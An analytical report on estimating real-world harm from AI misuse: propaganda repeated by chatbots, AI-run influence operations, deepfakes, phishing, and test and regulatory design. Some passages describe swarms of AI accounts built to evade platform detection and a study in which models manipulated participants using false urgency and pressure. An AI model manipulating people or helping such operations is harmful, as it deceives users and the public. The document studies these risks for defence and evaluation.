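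In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. Its report, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of 450 responses, debunked them in 48%, and gave no information in the other 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a very different figure in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 responses. Only 5% of the responses repeated false claims, and 8% cited the network's sites, often with a warning that the information was unverified or disputed.

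Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. To use invented figures, if chatbots repeated the claim in response to 5% of neutral questions and 48% of each of the other two types, the average would be (5 + 48 + 48) / 3, or about 34%. The two audits' results for neutral questions would then match. The audits also used different chatbots and false claims, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

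Each rate can be useful for a different forecast. The requests to spread a claim are relevant to how propagandists might use chatbots to write their material. The neutral questions are a better guide to what an ordinary voter would see, but even they aren't typical, because both audits chose subjects on which the network had published. Data from Grok and ChatGPT users suggest that 5% to 18% of queries are political, according to Bode and Groome. If one political query in 1,000 concerned one of the network's claims, a million queries of all kinds would produce only 17 to 61 answers that repeated one, even at NewsGuard's rate of 34%.

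Alyukov and colleagues think the problem comes from data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. When someone asks about an obscure false claim, the network's articles may be almost the only ones a chatbot can find. If so, the risk is concentrated in a few subjects and could grow suddenly when a new rumour spreads before journalists have examined it. Their audit can't show how often this happens, because its 416 responses came from only 13 questions. Responses to the same question tend to be similar, so a different set of questions could have produced a noticeably different rate.

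### Influence operations that used AI

*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a propaganda site's articles from before and after it adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet but had ties to Russia. It mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using AI to rewrite them. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

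In the harm equation, AI raised N and left s roughly unchanged, which is close to what Goldstein and colleagues' experiment implied. But readers have limited time, so more articles don't necessarily lead to more reading. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people changed their minds after visiting the site, and the operators could have changed other things when they adopted AI.

A site like this can also matter because of a single story. In late 2023 DCWeekly carried a false report that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and the rumour reached the debate in Congress over further aid. The rewritten articles may have helped by making the site look like a real newspaper, an effect that a study of the average article would not measure.

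AI companies can observe some operations directly because the operators use their products. Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, to argue that they are ineffective. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (the campaign stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (it leads to a policy change or a risk of violence). Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

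That evidence is now out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two campaigns that had been more successful. They scored 4 and 5, and were the first that OpenAI had reported as high-impact (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). The Russian operation, which scored 5, ran a fake research centre in Latin America and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation.

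A score on this scale measures where a story spreads and who repeats it, so it is poor evidence of how many people believed it. An article in a small newspaper counts as having spread beyond social media even if only a hundred people read it. The Iranian method is still worrying because the operators used AI to reach readers who already trusted the outlet. The 2024 operations produced plenty of material but failed because they had no readers, a problem this method partly avoids.

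AI's contribution to the Russian operation is less clear. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to write campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work came from human employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but the centre could probably have existed without it. The operators also had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so their internal reports are an unreliable record of it.

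### The dispute over missing evidence

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, they said, but most people saw few of them because they preferred mainstream sources. Making more would do little unless people wanted to read more. Kapoor and Narayanan also emphasise demand, arguing that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't need a polished fake to convince them. Simon argues that attention is hard to get and settled views are hard to shift. Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion too easy by giving an AI a willing listener who trusts it by default.

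Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a large group of AI-controlled accounts that have their own personalities and memories, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they meet. A swarm could join online communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for identical posts or synchronised activity, and a swarm could avoid both. On this view, the lack of visible success may mean that past operations used weaker systems, or that nobody detected the effective ones.

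The two sides disagree most about reach. If every new post competes for the same limited attention, better models will make little difference. But people also base their beliefs partly on what others seem to think, and a swarm of AI accounts could imitate a crowd more cheaply than any human organisation could. Experiments comparing one chatbot with one person don't test this effect, so they aren't evidence for or against it.

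The argument about weaker systems is somewhat convincing for 2024, but less so for 2026. By the midterms, campaigns could use models that beat professional canvassers in experiments, yet very few voters replied to their texts. But these texts were openly from campaigns, so the low reply rate provides little evidence about how well a hidden swarm would work.

The claim that covert influence is hard to detect is also plausible, within limits. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI could do this because the operators typed reports into ChatGPT. Operators who ran a downloadable model on their own computers would leave no such record. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026)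 reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had also weakened before the midterms. But an argument that treats every undetected campaign as a possible success can't be disproved, so its supporters need to say what evidence would change their minds.

### How much a failure to find an effect proves

A search that finds nothing is informative only if its power was high, meaning that it would probably have found a real effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is an effect after a search finds nothing is:

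prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Tadepalli finds the election results the most compelling evidence, because Republicans spent the most on AI adverts and still fell short of their polls. Suppose polls typically miss by 4 points, in the same direction everywhere, and we count a miss as a surprise only if chance would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. A late shift of 10 points would then produce a surprise about 71% of the time, but a 1-point shift only about 6% of the time. Someone who initially gave each shift a 50% chance of being real should, after seeing no surprise, lower that to 24% for the 10-point shift and barely change it for the 1-point shift.

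The comparison with polls also cannot detect persuasion that happened before the final polls. If AI adverts had won over voters in September, the October polls would already have reflected the change, and the result would have matched them.

Each kind of evidence has its own blind spot:

| Evidence | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results compared with final polls | Very large late shifts | Small shifts and earlier persuasion |
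| Databases of deepfakes | Fakes that attracted publicity | AI-written text and private messages |
| AI companies' reports | Operations using their models | Operations using downloadable models |
| Randomised field experiments | Modest effects of the tested method | Methods that nobody tested |

Randomised experiments are the most sensitive to small effects. The eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, for example, could probably have detected an average shift of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Its near-zero result is strong evidence against a large effect from that kind of chatbot, but the experiment didn't test fake crowds.

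Several weak searches can together provide stronger evidence than one. If five independent searches each have 20% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that all five miss a real effect is 33%, and if all five find nothing, a 50% prior that the effect exists falls to about 30%. But if all five miss the same hidden accounts, they aren't independent, and four of them add nothing. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that AI persuasion moved any of these national elections by 10 points, but it barely tests for a shift of a few tenths of a point.

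### Sexual deepfakes

While researchers were looking for political deepfakes, sexual deepfakes were doing more visible harm to private individuals. This was predictable from what deepfakes were already used for. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Politicians were victims too. In *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington* (2024), the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of such material depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Kapoor and Narayanan set sexual deepfakes aside as a real danger outside their subject, so their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover this harm.

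The limits on political persuasion do little to protect victims of sexual deepfakes. These images can humiliate someone even if everyone knows they are fake, and an audience of twenty classmates may be enough. In the harm equation, success at persuading people therefore hardly matters, and the total harm depends mainly on how many people make such images and how badly each image hurts the victim.

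Thorn, an American child-safety charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 1 in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), UNICEF reported a study of 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Closer searching could explain part of this 265-fold rise, but probably not most of it.

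These figures don't measure how much harm AI added, since some abusers would otherwise have used ordinary photo-editing software. A few mistaken answers can also skew surveys of rare experiences, and victims may be reluctant to say what happened. Bengio and colleagues say the harm is well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

The largest known surge came from a product change. In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with Grok, its built-in AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). The estimate for children is based on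 only about 100 images in the sample, so chance error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both figures count images rather than victims, and some of the adults may have consented. Testing whether Grok could make one such image would not have revealed the scale of the surge, which depended on how many people had easy access to the editing tool.

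## Putting the estimate together and designing better tests

Suppose a government in a country the size of the United States wants to know how much AI-written phishing will add to fraud losses next year. Its main evidence is the 2024 test in which 54% of students clicked on an automated email. If criminals send 300 million such emails, 54% of the emails succeed, and each victim loses $900, the total is $146 billion. That is seven times what people reported losing to all internet crime in the FBI's 2025 figures, so the projection can't be right.

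### A worked estimate

A better estimate uses every term of the harm equation, plus a fifth factor for the comparison with a world without AI. Call it a, the share of the harm that would not have happened otherwise:

counterfactual harm = N × r × s × L × a

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 100 million | 300 million | 900 million | Assumed |
| Reach (r) | 1% | 3% | 9% | Assumed |
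| Success (s) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | Click rate measured, the rest assumed |
| Loss (L) | $300 | $900 | $2,700 | Measured in complaints, then adjusted |
| Added share (a) | 10% | 30% | 90% | Assumed |

Nobody has a reliable count of attempts, so 300 million is a guess. Reach would be 3% if filters stopped 90% of the emails and people opened 30% of the rest.

The success rate starts with the 54% of students who clicked. Multiplying by 2.35%, the rate at which visitors to legitimate marketing sites pay, gives 1.3%. The students had agreed to receive marketing emails and got one that suited them, so a field ratio of one half lowers the rate to about 0.6%. The estimate uses a loss of $900 per victim, which is below the average of about $1,130 in the FBI's 2025 phishing complaints, to allow for people who lose small sums and don't complain. The added share is high if AI emails replace crude spam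 and low if they replace good emails written by people.

The central estimate is 300,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.006 × $900 × 0.3, or about $15 million. The naive projection was 10,000 times higher. Ignoring reach inflated it by a factor of 33, treating every click as a theft by a factor of 90, and ignoring the baseline by a factor of a little over 3.

Known totals provide a check on the result. Before the last factor is applied, the calculation gives 54,000 victims who lose a total of $49 million, a little under a quarter of the $216 million in phishing losses reported to the FBI. That is plausible, but it doesn't confirm any of the individual guesses.

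### Combining the uncertainties

Multiplying all the low values gives $60,000, and multiplying all the high values gives $3.5 billion. Each differs from the central estimate by a factor of 243. A range that wide would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the factors are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3 million.

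Independent errors partly cancel out. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If factor i is uncertain by a multiple of fᵢ either way, then:

combined uncertainty = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₅)²))

With five factors that are each uncertain by a multiple of three, the combined estimate is uncertain by a multiple of 3 to the power √5, or about 12. This gives a range of $1.2 million to $170 million. The range has a 90% chance of containing the true value if each original range did and the logarithms of the factors follow bell curves. The bell curves are only a rough fit here, since the added share can't exceed 100% and could be negative if defenders overreact to AI.

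The average over all the possibilities is about $44 million, three times the central estimate, because the range extends much further above that estimate than below it. Someone setting aside money to cover losses should use the average. In the same calculation, the chance of added losses above $100 million is about 10%.

The factors are probably not independent. At four cents per email, the central values give criminals about 16 cents in stolen money for each one they send, so they have a reason to send more. With the low values for reach, success and loss they would earn less than a cent per email, and most would stop. High success and high attempts therefore tend to go together. Other links work the other way, because a flood of emails may lead providers to tighten their filters. With the same ranges for each factor, the combined uncertainty could be:

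| How the errors are related | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | $1.2 million to $170 million |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.3 | 38 | $380,000 to $560 million |
| All move together perfectly | 243 | $60,000 to $3.5 billion |
| Attempts and reach at −0.8, the rest independent | 7.6 | $1.9 million to $110 million |

A fairly weak correlation between all the factors more than triples the combined uncertainty. Anyone who assumes independence without checking will usually report too narrow a range.

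### Choosing the next study

If all five factors are equally uncertain, learning one of them exactly reduces the combined uncertainty from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. More phishing tests on students would reduce it far less, because the existing test already measured the click rate to within a factor of about 1.4 either way. Even measuring the click rate perfectly would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 11.7 to 11.4.

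The number of attempts is a better target for more precise measurement. Counts of reported phishing emails are compatible with totals that differ a hundredfold, so an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way is more realistic than a factor of three. This raises the combined uncertainty from a factor of 12 to 24. Email providers could reverse that increase by counting attempts to within a factor of three, and they already hold much of the data.

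A forecaster should report the estimate as a range, with its assumptions and the likely direction of error. Here the payment rate is probably too high because it comes from shoppers who wanted to buy something, and the number of attempts is probably too low because sending more would be profitable. Attempts could easily grow tenfold, whereas correcting the payment rate might reduce the total by a factor of two or three. So the forecaster could report "$1 million to $170 million, more likely too low than too high". With the assumptions listed, a reader who expects filters to improve quickly would know which one to dispute.

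### How published risk models do it

Murray and colleagues apply the same logic in much more detail to nine cyberattack scenarios. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method, and they range from amateurs sending phishing emails to government spies stealing secrets. The team estimated the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and divided each attack into up to 14 types of step.

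They used police figures, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The team compared the best AI of late 2025 with a hypothetical one that could solve the hardest tasks they had selected. Models have improved so much since then that the hypothetical case may be the better guide to the present.

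Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to help, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For each of the 50 combinations of ten factors and five tasks, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

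The team combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values together. Each draw took all its values from the same expert. Suppose an optimist puts two factors at 1 each and a pessimist puts both at 10. Taking both values from the same expert gives a product of 1 or 100. Mixing their answers would give 10 half the time, which neither expert believes.

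In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the method also contributed to the fall. The experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This lowers the average even when the central guess stays the same, so AI can appear to reduce harm only because the estimator is more confident. In the phishing estimate, for example, cutting the combined uncertainty from a factor of 12 to a factor of 3 would reduce the average from $44 million to $18 million with the same central figure.

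On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The human experts had difficulties too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

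The large increase for phishing deserves particular caution, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer it from hacking skill. The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards, and they leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

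### The objection of false precision

A reader could reasonably ask why to publish numbers that nobody should use. "$15 million" sounds like a measurement, but most of the inputs behind it are guesses. A newspaper will probably drop the range, and an official may prefer a weak number to a sound verbal argument because the number can go into a spreadsheet.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may be imagining totals that differ a hundredfold. If one expects 3% of emails to reach a reader and the other expects 0.3%, they know what to measure. The team also notes that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods of calculating risk, partly by learning from failures.

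This reply is convincing when the inputs and ranges are public. Any government that decides how much to spend on email security is also assuming something about the losses, even if it doesn't write the assumption down. But the objection is serious when the ranges are too narrow. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI, where they should have been more uncertain because there is less evidence. Until somebody can compare such forecasts with actual losses, the estimates are most useful for finding the assumptions that matter.

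### Building realistic conditions into the test

Many trials compare an idea under the best possible conditions with doing nothing. In *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Al-Ubaydli and List recommend also testing the idea under the constraints it would face at full scale, which they call option C thinking. When List and colleagues opened a preschool near Chicago to test a curriculum, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally work in the district, because thousands of schools could not all hire exceptional ones. The makers of a smart thermostat skipped this step. Their device saved energy on its ideal settings, but most customers changed the settings and lost the savings.

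In a phishing test, option C could be a group that receives emails from a system set up by someone with no special training. The emails would come from a new account and go through ordinary spam filters. The test should also give the operators the advantages that criminals have, such as seeing which messages failed and rewriting them, while a security team updates the filters. Running several rounds, rather than one with fixed defences, would show whether the success rate rises or falls as both sides adapt.

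Realistic tests need many more participants. Suppose 54% of people who read an AI email click, against 27% for a human-written one. If everyone in the test reads the email, it needs about 48 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 3% read it, the click rates fall to 1.62% and 0.81%, and the test needs about 2,900 people per group. Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge the cost and worry that expensive trials will favour famous researchers at elite institutions. In AI, a stronger reason for concern is that the organisations best able to pay are often the companies whose models are being tested.

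Spreading a test across several places can make its estimate more precise without adding participants. Suppose the true click rate averages 10% but varies between employers with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test of 1,000 people at one employer estimates the average with a standard error of about 5.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of employer. Testing 100 people at each of ten employers reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points.

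*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations, several of which would help here. Researchers should keep the same model version throughout a trial and check whether the comparison group is secretly using AI. If AI raises a would-be scammer's success rate from 10% to 20%, but 30% of the comparison group also uses it, that group's success rate will be 13% and the measured effect will be 7 percentage points instead of 10. Researchers should also randomise whole teams or classes when members could influence one another.

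The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about cause and effect. When a tenth of tested ideas are true and a trial has 80% power, this raises the probability that a positive result is true from 64% to about 95%. Keeping the same power requires about 70% more participants. That seems worthwhile for a claim that will influence a model's release, but the stricter threshold doesn't make the participants or the setting any more realistic.

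### Field trials, forecasts and incidents

Researchers can make their tests more realistic in stages to avoid paying for a large trial of something that doesn't work. They could begin with volunteers who read every message, then use test accounts to measure how many messages pass the filters. If the technique still looked dangerous, one employer could allow a trial with its security team on duty, and then a dozen employers in different industries could do the same. Each stage would add a factor to the estimate that the previous one left out.

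Before each stage, the researchers should register a forecast by depositing a dated prediction where they can't alter it. Otherwise they can decide afterwards which of their guesses to call the prediction. Each new stage would also yield a field ratio for the technique, and these ratios would eventually replace guesses like the one half in the phishing estimate. Readers can use registered ranges to detect overconfidence. If a team publishes twenty 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the result. If only ten do, readers should widen the team's next range. Developers could register extreme-value forecasts of rare failures in the same way.

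After release, incident monitoring can provide evidence about actual attempts and losses, which no trial can. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to track serious incidents involving their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and report them to regulators. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The reports must describe the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Companies must also record any related patterns they detect, such as data on near misses.

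These rules suit large, visible events better than ordinary fraud. In the central phishing estimate, 54,000 people lose $900 each. No single theft looks like a serious incident, and neither the victim nor the bank is likely to know which model wrote the email. To measure this kind of harm, banks would have to check a random sample of fraud cases, including small ones, for signs of AI use.

### Separating manipulation from its effects

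A pre-release persuasion test can measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it changes what they think or do. Akbulut and colleagues call these propensity and efficacy in the Google DeepMind studies. They measured propensity by having another model search the replies for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform, and they measured efficacy relative to the information cards.

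Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the model's propensity to do so far more than its efficacy, and some tactics may have backfired. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt had less effect on participants, while those that maligned other people had more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Propensity still matters, because the researchers argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, by undermining their ability to reason. In the harm equation, how often a model manipulates its users without anyone asking it to affects the number of attempts, N, while efficacy corresponds to the success rate, s. The study can't be used to estimate that N, because even the version without manipulative instructions had a hidden goal of winning people over, which an ordinary chatbot normally lacks.

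The size of the effect also depended on the topic. The model was most effective in the investment studies, where participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and least effective on health supplements. Part of this difference may come from the cards shown to the comparison group. In the health studies, these looked like focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it, because results in one area did not predict results in another.

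### What companies and the EU require

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main one, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to fall under the revised framework.

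Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who thought the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. It also quoted an anonymous safety researcher who thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but calls its approach exploratory and has not set any capability thresholds that would trigger action. It argues that monitoring after release often addresses influence operations better than testing before release. OpenAI therefore doesn't require any particular result from a small persuasion test before it releases a model.

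OpenAI has a point, because attempts and reach depend on what people do with a model once they have it. But monitoring can't measure the success rate well, since the company rarely sees what happens to the people its customers target. It also starts only when people may already be suffering harm. The two kinds of evidence cover different terms of the harm equation, and a company could collect both.

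Google DeepMind does have a threshold for manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced it as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. The company measures that harm against a world without generative AI and describes this threshold, too, as exploratory.

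Google DeepMind runs small "early warning" tests to judge how close a model is to the threshold for dangerous ability. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the methods of the manipulation study as the foundation for these tests. Estimating severe harm from changed beliefs is harder, and the framework has no formula for it. A model could change beliefs substantially in a laboratory but add little harm because hardly anyone talks to it about the subject. The company also considers what rival models can already do when deciding whether to release a model.

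The EU Code has the most demanding evidence requirements. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its drafting chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, companies that follow it must always assess four risks, including manipulation, and judge their likelihood and severity. The European Commission defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. Fraud against individuals might not qualify unless it reached a very large number of people.

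The Code requires external validity, meaning that test results must be good enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Companies can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. Testers must also work at least as hard as likely misusers would to bring out the model's abilities, and outside evaluators must normally take part. But this definition covers only the model's behaviour, so a company could show that its model would be as manipulative in ordinary use as in testing without estimating how many people it would reach. The Code does list the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders as sources of risk, so a thorough assessment would have to consider them.

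All three sets of rules focus on severe harm, so they can leave out small losses spread across many people. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even the $170 million at the top of the phishing range is well below the dollar threshold, and it would come from thousands of separate crimes. A framework for catastrophes may reasonably ignore such losses, but then some other body, such as a financial regulator, has to estimate them.

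### Ethical limits on realistic tests

The most realistic fraud test would involve stealing money from strangers, which no ethics committee should approve. Akbulut and colleagues worked under a review board chaired by independent academics and put only small bonuses at stake. They still had to deceive participants into believing that invented charities and food supplements were real. Afterwards, all participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

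Protecting participants in this way limits what a study can measure. Explaining the study to participants at the end should remove their false beliefs, so researchers can't observe how long those beliefs would have lasted. Asking for consent makes people more alert, but if researchers leave out the study's purpose, as the phishing researchers did with the students, people can't fully agree to what happens to them. Excluding recently bereaved or confused people spares them distress, but may remove the group that would suffer most of the losses.

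Researchers can avoid some of these conflicts by randomising protection instead of attacks. A bank could give a new scam warning to a random half of its customers while the rest kept the existing one, then compare how much each half lost to real criminals. Nobody would face an additional attack, and the researchers would not cause the losses they measured. The bank should stop the trial and give everyone the new warning as soon as the benefit is clear. This design measures how much loss a defence prevents. If investigators could identify which scams used AI, they could also test whether the defence works as well against those scams as against others.

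When researchers need to test an attack itself, they can stop just before the harm. An employer can send its staff a fake phishing email that leads to a page explaining the trick, and a bank could let willing customers go through an imitation scam in which the final transfer moves no money. Stopping earlier is safer, but researchers then have to assume a number in the estimate for each step they leave out.
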